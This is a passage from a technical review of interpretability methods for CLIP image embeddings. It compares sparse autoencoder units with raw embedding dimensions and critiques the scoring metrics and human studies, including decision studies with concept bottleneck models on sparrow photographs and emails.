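A small example suggests a reason. Suppose we have two photographs of woodpeckers with a similarity of 0.9, a boat and a plate of food, and that all other similarities are 0. An SAE unit and an embedding dimension respond as follows:

| Image | SAE unit | Rescaled | Embedding dimension | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker A | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
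| Woodpecker B | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Boat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Plate of food | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

For the SAE unit, the two woodpeckers are the only pair with nonzero weight, so the score is 0.9. For the embedding dimension, each woodpecker also forms a pair with the boat, with a weight of 0.5, so the score is $0.9/(1+0.5+0.5)=0.45$. If we add 99 unrelated images on which both units have an activation of 0, the SAE unit still scores 0.9. But 0 is halfway between the embedding dimension's lowest and highest values, so each new image gets a rescaled activation of 0.5 on that dimension. The weights then add up to 1,338.5, and the dimension's score falls below 0.001, even though the top two images for both units are still the two woodpeckers.

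The general reason is easier to see from a formula in Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, who found a faster way to compute the score. Let $h_n$ be the second model's embedding of image $n$, scaled to length 1. Then

$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\|w\|^2-v}{u^2-v},\qquad w=\sum_n\tilde a_nh_n,\quad u=\sum_n\tilde a_n,\quad v=\sum_n\tilde a_n^2.$$

When many images have substantial activations, $v$ is negligible and the score is close to $\|w/u\|^2$, the squared length of the weighted average embedding. If most of the rescaled activations are near 0.5, this average nearly equals the plain average over all images. The score is then roughly the average similarity between two random images, regardless of what the top images show. With 50,000 images and typical activations of 0.5, the pairs among the top 16 images together carry less than one two-millionth of the total weight.

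The reported figures fit this account. When Pach and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with a CLIP model as the judge of similarity, the embedding dimensions' average score rose from 0.01 to 0.48. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an average similarity of 0.485 between ImageNet images under CLIP. So the embedding dimensions seem to score about the same as random pairs of images, and we can learn almost nothing from the 0.01 about whether a person would recognise a theme in a dimension's top images.

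The score does measure a real difference between SAE units and embedding dimensions, though. An SAE unit is off for most images, so when it is on, the image probably resembles the others that activate it. An embedding dimension has some value for every image, and a reader can learn little from a middling one. This matters for explanations because the photograph being explained is rarely among a dimension's top 16 images.

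SAE units can have the same problem in a milder form. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues show a unit whose strongest activations are all on polar bears and ice, but whose weaker ones include sports and food. When they trained SAEs with an added penalty for low monosemanticity, this unit responded mostly to bears at every strength. The monosemanticity score rose, as expected when training rewards it directly. Class purity, the share of a unit's activating images that belong to its most common class, also rose, in the best case from 0.152 to 0.723.

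### The best unit and the typical unit

Comparing the best units of each kind favours wide SAEs for another reason. If a unit is active on only two images, its score is the similarity of those two images. That score would be close to 1 for two nearly identical photographs, even if the unit had no use beyond them, and could be negative for two unrelated ones. An SAE with 49,152 units has many more chances of producing both extremes than one with 768.

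The first table shows this pattern, with the best score rising to 1.00 and the worst falling to −0.10 as the SAE gets wider, while the average peaks at 0.19 and then declines. Pach and colleagues illustrate a highly monosemantic unit with close-up photographs of koalas that score 0.9, so a score of 1.00 probably requires near-duplicates. Such units can't explain the whole advantage, however. In an SAE 16 times as wide as the embedding, only 10 of the 12,288 units were active on fewer than 16 of ImageNet's training images. In an SAE of the same width as the embedding, about 90% of the units scored higher than the embedding dimensions.

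Allowing more units to be active at once lowers the average coherence score but preserves more of the embedding. With one active unit per image, the average was 0.37, and the SAE reconstructed 31% of the variance in the embedding. With 50 active units, the average fell to 0.07, and the SAE reconstructed 75%.

Qin and colleagues' results for the typical SAE unit are less encouraging. They use a measure by Dreyer and colleagues that is also called Clarity but is unrelated to Panousis and Marcos's formula. It is the average similarity between all the images that activate a unit above a very low threshold, weighted equally. On ImageNet, two publicly available SAEs for CLIP had an average Clarity of 0.519 and 0.521, against 0.485 for random pairs of images. These averages exclude more than half of the SAEs' units, which were active on fewer than two images. The low threshold admits many weak activations,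 which probably lowers the averages. Even so, a randomly chosen SAE unit is evidently very different from the best one.

### What people recognise

Pach and colleagues also checked their score against human judgement. They showed people the top 16 images of one unit beside those of another and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". They collected three answers to each of 1,000 such questions from a pool of 71 people on a crowdsourcing platform, and took the majority's choice.

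The majority agreed with the score 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The earlier version of the paper gave 79.0%. The 82.8% figure is calculated as if small and large differences in score were equally common. People agreed with the score only 57% of the time when two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% of the time when they differed by more than 0.8.

The researchers in this study drew embedding dimensions at random from CLIP's final layer and units at random from three SAEs, two trained on CLIP and one on the similar model SigLIP. But they report only the overall agreement, which combines questions comparing an embedding dimension with an SAE unit and questions comparing two SAE units. The study therefore supports the score as a rough guide to what people recognise, but does not show how often people preferred an SAE unit to an embedding dimension. Anyone could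 calculate this from the released data, which list both units and the majority's choice for every question.

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) directly compares SAE units with a network's own channels, which are the inner-layer counterparts of embedding dimensions. It inserts the SAEs into B-cos networks, image classifiers designed so that one can trace each activation back to the pixels that caused it. The study sampled 100 SAE units and 30 channels from an early layer, and the same numbers from a late one. Its 38 volunteers rated the interpretability of these units and channels from 1 to 5, based on the ten images that activated each one most.

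The volunteers found the SAE units far more interpretable than the channels at both layers. Random sampling makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of the best units would be. The volunteers also saw some SAE units with the relevant pixels highlighted and others without. Highlighting raised the ratings of units that people had found hard to interpret, by about half a point in the early layer. For instance, people who saw only whole photographs could not tell that one unit responded to upward-facing curves. People may therefore fail to recognise some units because of how they are displayed, and a better display could make embedding dimensions easier to recognise too.

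Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also have a consistency score. For each image, it averages DINOv2's features over the pixels that activate the unit, and then compares these averages between images. It uses only the 5% of images with the highest activations, which keeps the thousands of middling activations of a dense dimension from dominating the result. In one network, the SAE units scored 0.37 on average and the network's own channels 0.09. For late-layer units, the score correlated positively with the ratings of all 38 volunteers, and the rank correlation was above 0.7 for 20 of them. The way Pach and colleagues weight the images therefore does not fully explain the advantage of SAE units over a network's own units.

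Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, with a much larger sample. Their three experiments, with 560 participants in total, compared single neurons with sparse features that each combine many neurons of a layer. People found the combined features easier to interpret, especially in the network's deepest layers. These features also contributed more to the network's decisions.

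The results of the two studies agree in direction, but neither study tested CLIP's final embedding. Inner channels and neurons differ from embedding dimensions in whether training gives the individual axes any meaning, and this difference could matter a great deal.

### Are the embedding's axes special?

Experiments can test whether the embedding's original axes are special by checking whether the dimensions are harder to recognise after a random rotation mixes them together.

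In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues tested this on AlexNet, an early image classifier, which they had trained to recognise scenes. They counted how many different labelled concepts, such as objects and textures, matched at least one of the 256 units in its fifth convolutional layer. If most directions in the layer's representation space are about equally interpretable, a random rotation of that space should change which concepts appear but not how many. If training has aligned the units with meaningful directions, the rotation should lower the count.

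The count dropped, and larger rotations made it drop further. The extended paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant drop in both networks it tested. Because a rotation can be undone, the rotated units contained the same information but were harder to interpret.

We can't assume the same for CLIP. AlexNet applies a ReLU to each unit separately, so the axes play a different role in training from other directions. CLIP's final embedding comes from a linear projection with no ReLU after it, and rotating the embedding space does not change the training objective.

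Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, developed a statistical test for preferred directions in CLIP's embedding space. They put the embeddings of $n$ images into the rows of a matrix $A$ and decompose it as $A=UDV^\top$. Each column of $U$ describes how the images vary along one principal direction, scaled so that all the directions have equal variance. One of their two test statistics is the average size of the columns' excess kurtosis:

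$$\mathrm{kurtosis}(X)=\frac{\mathbb E[(X-\mu)^4]}{\big(\mathbb E[(X-\mu)^2]\big)^2}-3$$

This is 0 for a normal distribution and large when most images have values near zero and a few have extreme ones, as expected of a direction that encodes a particular concept. The other statistic is the greatest sparsity achievable by rotating $U$. To find what values to expect if the embeddings had no preferred directions, they apply a separate random rotation to each image's embedding, which scatters the embeddings evenly over all directions but keeps their lengths.

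Both statistics were far outside the range expected by chance for ImageNet photographs, but well within it for images of pure noise (p-values of 0.62 and 0.81). CLIP's embedding space therefore has preferred directions, at least for natural images, which is encouraging for methods that search that space for concepts.

But the test can't tell us whether the embedding's own axes are among these directions. Applying the same rotation $R$ to all the embeddings gives

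$$AR=UD(R^\top V)^\top,$$

which has the same $U$ as before. The test would therefore give the same result whether the axes lined up perfectly with the concepts or not at all. Testing the axes themselves would require repeating Bau and colleagues' experiment on CLIP's final embedding, with people or a suitable score judging the dimensions before and after a random rotation. If nothing changed, the 768 dimensions would be just one arbitrary set of axes among infinitely many, and showing that people can't recognise them would say little about the embedding as a whole.

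Training can also make the axes meaningful. Qin and colleagues added a ReLU after CLIP's final projection and widened the embedding to 55,296 dimensions. The ReLU removes negative values, and most rotations would bring them back, so the choice of axes now matters. In the two models they trained this way, fewer than 1% of the dimensions were active for a given image, and the dimensions had an average Clarity of 0.549 and 0.559 on ImageNet, higher than the two SAEs. The first model still classified 77.1% of ImageNet images correctly without task-specific training, compared with 78.0% for an ordinary CLIP model, and it was slightly better on average over six benchmarks. The embedding dimensions of these models are themselves the sparse units, so no separate method is needed to extract them.

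### Units that are hard to interpret or steer

SAE units may be easier to recognise on average, but many are still obscure. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) examines all 65,536 units of an SAE trained on an inner layer of CLIP. It scores each unit's interpretability by how well CLIP-Dissect matches the unit to its name.

They also measured steerability, meaning whether activating a unit has the effect its name suggests. For this they used LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP. They gave it a blank white image, set one unit to a high value, and asked what the image showed. A unit named "bread" is steerable if LLaVA answers "bread" or something close to it. Counting scores above the average as high, they found:

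| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low interpretability | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| High interpretability | 19.9% | 18.8% |

Kulkarni and colleagues emphasise that only 18.8% of the units are high on both interpretability and steerability. But "high" only means above average, so this percentage doesn't measure how many units are good enough to use. The weak relationship between the two properties is more interesting. About 39% of the units are high on interpretability and 44% on steerability. If the properties were independent, we would expect 17% to be high on both, which is close to the actual figure. A unit that matches its name well is therefore hardly more likely than others to have the expected effect on LLaVA.

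LLaVA may be part of the reason. Pach and colleagues found that activating a unit for golden retrievers could make LLaVA mention any kind of dog, and they suggest that the language model may not distinguish breeds as finely as the SAE does. Interpretability scores also depend on the list of possible names. Kulkarni and colleagues used 1,197 concepts, so a unit that responded only to koalas would score poorly if "koala" was not on the list, even though a person could recognise the concept from the unit's images.

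Even an SAE with 65,536 units can lack a unit for a particular concept. In a list of 4,729 concepts written for ImageNet's classes, 27% were not the best name for any unit, although the SAE had been trained on ImageNet. The same was true of 72% of 20,000 common English words, which is less surprising because many words do not describe anything visible.

To fix this, they discarded more than half of the units and added new ones trained to match CLIP's scores for the missing concepts. The average CLIP-Dissect score rose from 0.154 to 0.244. This test is somewhat circular, because the training targets also came from a CLIP model, although a smaller one than the model used for testing. The monosemanticity score, which does not depend on names, rose only from 0.517 to 0.556.

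### How accurate are automatic names?

People rarely look at thousands of units themselves, so most concept methods name them automatically. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) tested the accuracy of such names by checking whether they predict which images activate a unit. They showed GPT-4.1 some images that activated the unit and some that did not, and asked it to describe the difference. They then gave the description back to GPT-4.1 with new images and asked which of them the description fit.

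The results are F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Recall is the share of activating images that the description picks out. Random guessing would give 50%. With the best settings, names for SAE units reached about 67% on synthetic faces, 70% on microscope images of tissue and 71% on satellite images. The image models were DINOv3 and, for tissue, a specialised model, so the figures for CLIP might differ.

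To check whether the naming method was at fault, Meissen and colleagues also trained linear probes to detect labelled attributes of the faces, and had GPT-4.1 name the probes' directions in the same way. The generated names scored 85.2%, close to the 88.2% for the true labels, so GPT-4.1 can find a good name when a direction has one. The lower scores for SAE units suggest that many of them do not correspond to anything that can be described briefly. However, the test is strict because it counts an SAE unit as active whenever its activation is above zero, and the weakest activations are often the least coherent.

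The choice of images also affects how accurate the names are. For tissue and satellite images, names based on the most strongly activating images were six percentage points less accurate than names based on a broader sample. One unit responded to tissue with unusually little staining, but its strongest activations were on empty slides, which have no tissue to stain. A person shown only the top images would easily recognise what they had in common but be wrong about what the unit does on ordinary slides.

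## How people rate concept explanations and how well they decide with them

Using an explanation takes more than seeing what a unit's top images have in common. A birdwatcher who reads "woodpecker, because of a red head and no rosy breast" has to judge the list as a whole and then decide whether to believe the label. Researchers have studied the first step with rating studies, in which people say how good an explanation seems to them. They have studied the second with decision studies, in which people classify images with the model's help and the researchers count how many they get right. Rating studies are cheap to run and mostly favour the researchers' own method. Decision studies are rarer and show smaller gains.

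### What the raters compared

Yang and colleagues had people rate LaBo's concepts on factuality and groundability. A concept is factual if it describes images of its class, and groundable if it describes the images that CLIP matches to it most strongly. A concept can meet one criterion without the other. For example, "a long, curved beak" is true of ibises, but the images CLIP matches to the phrase most strongly might show parrots. Neither rating depends on what the classifier predicts.

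Bhalla and colleagues asked people to compare whole explanations for 20 ImageNet images with correct predictions. For each image, participants saw the six most important concepts according to SpLiCE and according to a competitor, either the Label-Free CBM or IP-OMP. Like SpLiCE, IP-OMP rebuilds the embedding from a few concept vectors, but it chooses the concepts for the task and allows negative weights. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how relevant the concepts were to the image, how relevant they were to the prediction, and how informative they were. SpLiCE scored significantly higher on relevance to the image and on informativeness. Bhalla and colleagues do not claim a significant advantage on relevance to the prediction, the only question about the classifier. This makes sense because SpLiCE describes the embedding and gives the same list of words whatever the classifier predicts.

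*Concepts from Representations* tested its method, PCBM-ReD, with 39 internally recruited volunteers. Each volunteer saw ten images, each with a prediction and the top concepts behind it, and rated three statements per image: that the concepts were visible features, that they described the image faithfully, and that they had a clear causal relationship to the prediction. The explanations came from PCBM-ReD, from LaBo, or from a version of PCBM-ReD without the step where a language model filters out poor concepts. The full method did best overall. In one sample question, a competing explanation for the prediction "foxglove" lists "is also known as the hollyhock", which is false, "used in medicinal teas and tinctures", which can't be seen in a photograph, and "beautiful deep pink color".

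On pictures of food, however, LaBo scored higher. The researchers say this is because multimodal models struggle to describe a cooked dish without naming it, while a language model that knows the dish's name can list its ingredients. Raters who know the dish may then agree with a listed ingredient they can't see.

Volunteers had no way to judge the statement about a causal relationship. They saw an image, a label and a few phrases, none of which shows what caused the prediction, so they could only judge whether the phrases would be good reasons for a person to choose that label. PCBM-ReD also uses far more concepts than it displays. Its search for the number of nonzero concept weights per image starts at 650, so the few displayed concepts may account for only a small part of the class score.

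Both studies used only correct predictions, which makes it hard to tell an explanation from a caption. If a model correctly calls a bird a cardinal, "red feathers" and "a crest" describe the photograph and also sound like good reasons for the label, so a method that described the picture without using the classifier would get high ratings. If the model had called the same cardinal a tanager, a good caption would still mention the crest, but a good explanation would have to show why the model got the bird wrong.

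### A rating study that included the original embedding

In three small studies, Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, tested a method called CEDAR. It rotates the embedding instead of expanding it as an SAE does, so 768 dimensions remain 768 dimensions. The rotation is chosen so that a few coordinates hold most of the information. Take the embedding $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. Keeping only one coordinate preserves a quarter of its squared length, but if we rotate the axes until one of them points along the embedding, a single coordinate preserves all of it. CEDAR learns one rotation $U$ for all images by minimising the average of

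$$\big\|z-\big(U^{-1}\,\Pi_k(U(z-b))+b\big)\big\|_1,$$

where $b$ is the average embedding and $\Pi_k$ keeps the $k$ largest coordinates and sets the others to zero. Each new axis then gets the name of the word whose text embedding is closest to it.

The first two studies compared CEDAR with an SAE. In one, 23 people saw eight images with two five-concept lists each, one from each method, and preferred CEDAR's list more often. In the other, 22 people saw eight images with six concepts each, three from each method, and ticked more of CEDAR's concepts as relevant. In an example from the paper, the SAE's concepts for a picture of a dog include "marley" and "petrol", while CEDAR's include "dog", "husky" and "wolf". Each study used only eight images, so a couple of unlucky lists could change the result considerably.

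The third study included the original embedding. Its 21 participants rated three captions for each of ten images as describing the image, partly describing it or not describing it. The same text decoder generated one caption from the full embedding, one from CEDAR's shortened version, and one from the original embedding with all but its largest coordinates set to zero. Captions from the shortened original embedding mostly got the lowest rating. Captions from CEDAR's version got ratings close to those for the full embedding.

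In the one rating study with a raw-embedding condition, the raw embedding did about as well as the concept method. But participants only read captions generated by a decoder, and never saw a dimension, a concept or a neighbouring image. The study therefore tests how much information remains after an embedding is shortened, and CEDAR is trained to minimise the information lost. The poor captions from the shortened original suggest that no small set of the embedding's own coordinates holds most of the information about an image. We would expect this if the axes are arbitrary, and shortening a randomly rotated embedding might well have produced equally poor captions.

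| Study | Compared with | Images | Original embedding included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhalla and colleagues (SpLiCE) | Label-Free CBM, IP-OMP | 20, all classified correctly | No |
| *Concepts from Representations* (PCBM-ReD) | LaBo, PCBM-ReD without filtering | 10 per person, all classified correctly | No |
| Kubaty and colleagues, concept lists (CEDAR) | An SAE | 8 in each of two studies, no classification | No |
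| Kubaty and colleagues, captions (CEDAR) | Full and shortened original embedding | 10, no classification | Yes, but only through captions |

### Trust in eight models

Panousis and Marcos asked people a harder question, whether a model had classified a bird photograph correctly. They drew 100 photographs at random from CUB, so their study also included wrong predictions. Participants saw the concepts the model had used, up to 70 of them, with supporting contributions in green and opposing ones in red, and judged from this information alone. They answered on a scale from −2 ("I'm almost sure it's WRONG") to 2 ("I'm almost sure it's RIGHT"). Fifty people judged 30 cases each, and a model's trust score was the average of the answers about it.

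Trust correlated at 0.97 with the study's Clarity metric, which combines sparsity, concept precision and class accuracy, and at 0.94 with concept precision alone. Although the study collected about 1,500 answers, each correlation is based on only eight data points, one per model. The 100 photographs yielded 800 combinations of photograph and model, so there were eight models. The reported p-values confirm this, since sparsity's correlation of 0.63 would have its reported p-value of 0.093 with eight data points.

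With so few points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.86 to nearly 1 for Clarity's correlation and from about 0.70 to 0.99 for precision's. The study therefore can't show that Clarity predicts trust better than precision does.

The eight models also fall into two groups. Those whose concept scores come from a layer trained on human labels averaged 0.79 for trust and 0.56 for Clarity, while those that use CLIP's own similarities averaged −0.03 and 0.25. Because Clarity varies little within each group, a model's group alone would predict its Clarity with a correlation of roughly 0.95. Almost any measure that separates the two groups would therefore correlate strongly with trust. The study gives good evidence that people trust explanations from the label-trained layers more, but little evidence about Clarity's exact formula.

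It is also unclear whether this trust was deserved. Suppose people could tell perfectly from the concepts whether a model was right, and always answered 2 or −2. A model with accuracy $a$ would then have an average trust of

$$2a-2(1-a)=4a-2,$$

or 0.8 for an accuracy of 70% and 1.2 for 80%. Trust would rise in step with accuracy. In the study, the correlation between the two was −0.47. With eight models, this is not significantly different from zero, but it gives no sign that people trusted the more accurate models more. A better test would compare people's answers for the correct and incorrect predictions of the same model. If the two averages were equal, the explanations would have made people more or less trusting without helping them to spot mistakes.

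### Why a plausible explanation can mislead

In an ordinary CBM, the largest contributions almost always support the predicted class, because the model predicts the class with the highest total. If the model mistakes a Savannah sparrow for a Le Conte's sparrow, its explanation will list features of Le Conte's sparrows, such as a warm-coloured chest. This gives someone who doesn't know the birds a seemingly good reason to believe the wrong label.

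Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) found this problem with earlier kinds of explanation in *HIVE*, a set of studies with nearly 1,000 participants. They tested four methods that explain a prediction with heat maps, image patches or similar-looking parts of training images. The explanations made people more inclined to believe predictions, even wrong ones, and were not distinctive enough for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones. None of the four methods used named concepts, so the result may not carry over to CBMs. A named concept gives the reader something to check in the photograph, such as whether the chest is really orange, but this only works if the feature is visible and the reader looks for it.

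### Two sparrows and 342 people

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do this in practice. Their two studies, one on birds and one on emails, had 705 participants in total. In the bird study, 342 people recruited online each classified ten photographs as either a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. The model was a CBM on a frozen CLIP image encoder. Its six concepts were a warm-coloured eyebrow, a warm-coloured chest and plain sides for the Le Conte's sparrow, and a crested head, a white throat and a striped chest for the Savannah sparrow.

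Each participant was in one of four groups. The first had no help, the second saw only the model's label, and the third saw the label and six boxes, blue for concepts the model had detected and grey for the rest. The fourth could also click on a box to change it and see whether the label changed. Nobody learned whether their answers were right. For every participant, the model was right about eight photographs and wrong about two, so a person who always copied its labels would have scored 80%.

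| Condition | All photographs | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The approximate figures follow from the other two columns and could be off by four or five points because of rounding.

Both groups with concepts did significantly better than the group without help, while the label-only group did not. But the comparison that matters here is between concepts and label only, and it showed no significant difference, with corrected p-values of 1 for fixed concepts and 0.64 for editable ones. The concept groups were three and four points ahead of the label-only group, which could be chance.

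The last two columns also show that the improvement over unaided people came from cases where the model was right, in which all three kinds of help made people significantly more accurate. When the model was wrong, no difference between the groups was significant, but all three groups with help seem to have done worse than people on their own. With fixed concepts, people apparently followed the model more often whether it was right or wrong, much as in *HIVE*. This helps with a model that is right 80% of the time but would be harmful with a poor one.

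Part of any benefit from concepts may come from a field guide rather than from the explanations. Everyone saw three sample photographs of each species before starting. The concept groups also got a short guide that defined the six features, marked where on the bird to look and listed which species each feature indicated. The label-only group did not get this guide. A person could use it and ignore the boxes. Separating the two effects would require a group that received the guide and the model's label but no concept scores.

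The setting also favoured concepts. Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts, to limit how much people had to read, and kept only photographs in which all the relevant body parts were visible. They checked the concept labels for these photographs by hand instead of relying on CUB's species-level labels.

Even so, two of the names didn't match what the model had learned, because the researchers had reworded some of CUB's attributes to make them easier to understand. The detector labelled "crested head" had learned from the attribute "brown crown", and the one labelled "warm-coloured eyebrow" from "buff nape" (the nape is the back of the neck). People can therefore decide reasonably well using an explanation with some wrong names, which is a reason not to treat good decisions as evidence of concept faithfulness.

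### How people edited the concepts

Behind each box is a score $c_j$ between −1 and 1, and the model computes

$$P(\text{Savannah})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_j w_jc_j}}.$$

Clicking on a box sets its score to the opposite extreme. In an invented example, "striped chest" has a weight of 1.2 and a score of −0.5, and the six contributions add up to −0.4. The model gives the Savannah sparrow a probability of 40%, so it predicts Le Conte's. A participant who sees stripes clicks on the box. The score becomes 1, the sum rises by $1.2\times1.5=1.8$ to 1.4, and the probability rises to 80%, which changes the label to Savannah sparrow.

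The boxes show only whether a concept is on or off, while the model also uses the strength of each score. Two photographs with the same pattern of boxes can therefore get different labels, and the instructions warned participants about this.

On average, participants with editable concepts made 9.6 changes over the ten photographs. They edited mostly in the right places but left most errors alone, changing 33% of the boxes that disagreed with the reference labels and 5% of those that agreed. They correctly classified 88% of the photographs where they made at least one edit and 79% of the others.

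An edit gives the participant no new information about the bird, because the participant supplies the observation and the model computes the label from it. Someone who sets all six boxes to the Savannah pattern will get the answer "Savannah". Editing may help mainly because it makes people examine the chest, the throat and the sides one by one. If so, a paper checklist might also help.

Of the 86 people who could edit, 30 never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them, the group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, and its lead over the label-only group became statistically significant (p = 0.049). That would mean the 30 non-editors were right about 77% of the time, slightly less often than the label-only group.

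People who click on boxes may be more careful or motivated than people who don't, so they might have done better under any condition. The label-only group presumably contained careless people too, but it had no boxes to click on, so nobody could identify and remove them. Excluding people from only one group undoes the random assignment that made the groups comparable. The higher accuracy on edited photographs has a similar self-selection problem, because participants chose which ones to edit.

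The bird study also excluded 209 of its 551 participants before the analysis, nearly all of them for failing an attention check. Of those who failed, 130 had no help, 38 saw only the label, 19 saw fixed concepts and 9 could edit the concepts. The checks were hidden in on-screen text that the group with no help had little other reason to read. If the people who failed were also worse at the task, the exclusions left unusually attentive people in the first two groups and made the benefit of concepts look smaller than it was. The researchers later assigned people to particular conditions to fill the gaps, but the results were the same for the first 400 participants, who were all assigned at random.

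### Emails, where the concepts are vaguer

In the second study, 363 people classified ten emails as legitimate or fraudulent. The concepts were cues such as "time pressure", "problem alert" and "reply request". Most people are more familiar with this task than with identifying sparrows, but the concepts are more subjective. When two of the researchers labelled the study's emails independently, they agreed on 74% of the concept labels, compared with 90% for the birds. The model worked on text, so the study is evidence about concept explanations in general, not about CLIP.

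Accuracy was 76% without help, 81% with the label, and 83% with either fixed or editable concepts. This time the label alone improved accuracy significantly, but adding concepts again made no significant difference overall. When the model was wrong, however, people with fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people with only the label. This difference was only just significant ($p=0.047$). So concepts helped people reject wrong labels for the emails, but seem to have done the opposite for the birds. This may be because people can judge an email for themselves, so a dubious concept makes them suspicious. They have less knowledge to check the model's reasons against when they see an unfamiliar sparrow.

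Editing concepts brought no visible benefit here. People changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones, and they were about equally accurate on emails with edits (82%) and without (83%). The 56 of 87 people who edited at least once had no significant advantage over the label-only group.

Bogani and colleagues argue from this that self-selection can't fully explain the result for birds, since leaving out the people who didn't edit should then have improved the email results just as much. But it did improve them somewhat, raising the odds of a correct answer with editable concepts, relative to no help, from 1.65 to 2.04. So the people who edited seem to have been better at the task, even though editing a particular email made no difference to whether they got it right. We would expect this if more careful people edit more. The same could be true of the birds, along with some real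 benefit from editing.

### Confidence and trust

People who could edit the concepts were more confident about the birds than people without help, with a median of 4 against 3 on a scale from 0 to 6. Confidence about the emails did not differ between the groups.

Concepts did not increase trust in the model. On a questionnaire with eight statements, the three groups with help had similar overall scores in both studies. On one statement, that the system does better than a novice human, people who had edited at least once agreed less than the label-only group did (median 4 versus 5 out of 7 for the birds, and 3.5 versus 4 for the emails). Someone who has just corrected a model's mistakes has good reason to think less of it, so lower trust doesn't necessarily mean the explanation failed, although a study that measured success by trust would count it as a failure.

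The researchers also looked at whether wrong concepts lead people to reject a correct label. On bird photographs that the model had classified correctly, each additional wrong concept was associated with lower odds of a correct answer when people could not edit the concepts (odds ratio 0.72), but not when they could. The difference between the two groups was significant, but the decline in the first group was not significant by itself, and no photograph in the analysis had more than two wrong concepts. This is at most a hint that wrong concepts make a model less useful, and that letting people correct them may limit the damage.

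### Earlier decision studies

Before this, the main study of how people make decisions with CBMs was *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* by Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025). It found some evidence that editing concepts improves the joint performance of the person and the model, particularly when the model is not very accurate. This fits the idea that editing helps most when there are mistakes to correct.

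Bogani and colleagues point out several limits of the study. It had 13 people per condition, and its task, the card game Blackjack, is not a typical use of CBMs. Participants used a continuous slider to change yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the dealer's cards were worth ten, and it is unclear what a middle position would mean. There was also no condition without help, so the study can't show how much the model helped. In a second experiment, people with expertise in dermatology classified medical images, a much more realistic task. But it had no condition without help, none with only the label and none with fixed concepts, so if the experts did well, it would be unclear whether the label, the concepts or the editing was responsible.

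Das and colleagues (2023) found that concept explanations helped people improve at two game-like tasks. Participants played alone, then with explanations, then alone again, so the study measured what they had learned, not how well they decided while seeing an explanation. Each condition had 15 participants.

### What the label-only condition can show

The label-only condition is the closest these decision studies came to a comparison with the raw embedding. In the bird study, the label came from the same CBM as in the concept conditions, so all the groups with help got equally good advice. Apart from chance, any difference between these groups must come from what else was on the screen or in the instructions. The bird study is therefore a good test of whether concepts add something to a bare label. They added three or four percentage points, which may be due to chance.

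This comparison doesn't test whether concepts are more interpretable than the embedding, because the label-only group saw no explanation. The label was computed from CLIP's 768 numbers, but participants saw neither those numbers nor other images with similar embeddings. Even if concepts had beaten the label by a wide margin, showing participants similar sparrows of known species might have worked as well or better. The label also came from the CBM's six concepts rather than a linear probe on the full embedding, so the label-only condition doesn't show how well people would decide with predictions made directly from the embedding.

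## Whether explanations let people or language models predict the model's output

In the sparrow study of Bogani and colleagues, people could score well without understanding the model, either by copying its labels or by checking the field guide. In simulatability tests, people instead have to predict the model's output, including its mistakes. If a model tends to mistake Savannah sparrows for Le Conte's sparrows in warm evening light, someone who understands the model should expect it to mislabel the next Savannah sparrow photographed at sunset. Participants in Panousis and Marcos's study judged whether a prediction was right, which is a different skill, because a person who knows birds can spot a mistake without knowing anything about the model.

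Researchers have also used simulatability tests to compare an embedding's own dimensions with concepts extracted from it, but the models they explained classify text, not images.

### Three phases and a score

The standard test has three phases. In the introduction, the participant, also called the simulator, learns what the classes are and may see a general explanation, such as the most important concepts for each class. In the learning phase, the simulator sees some inputs with the model's predictions and explanations for them. In the test phase, the simulator sees new inputs without predictions or explanations and guesses what the model will output. A control group goes through the same phases but never sees an explanation.

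If $f(x_i)$ is the model's prediction for input $x_i$ and $\psi(x_i)$ is the simulator's guess, the score on $n$ test inputs is

$$\text{score}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\{\psi(x_i)=f(x_i)\}.$$

The formula doesn't use the true label. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) divide this score by the control group's score and call the result Utility. A Utility above 1 means the explanations helped.

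The test must omit explanations because they often give away the answer. Anyone who sees that a CBM's largest contributions all support "woodpecker" can guess the prediction without having learned anything about the model. Colin and colleagues describe an extreme case, a heat map that only encodes the predicted class. People who saw it during the test would get a perfect score without knowing how the model works. When the test omits explanations, people have to apply the rules they learned in the learning phase.

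People can also predict a model's output without understanding the model, by giving the true label. If a model is right about 90% of the test photographs, a birdwatcher who has never seen the model can score 90% by naming the birds. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore chose test items so that the model was right on exactly half of them, and always giving the true label would score 50%. They also required an answer for every item, so that an explanation method couldn't look good by covering only a few easy cases.

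### Most explanations did not help people

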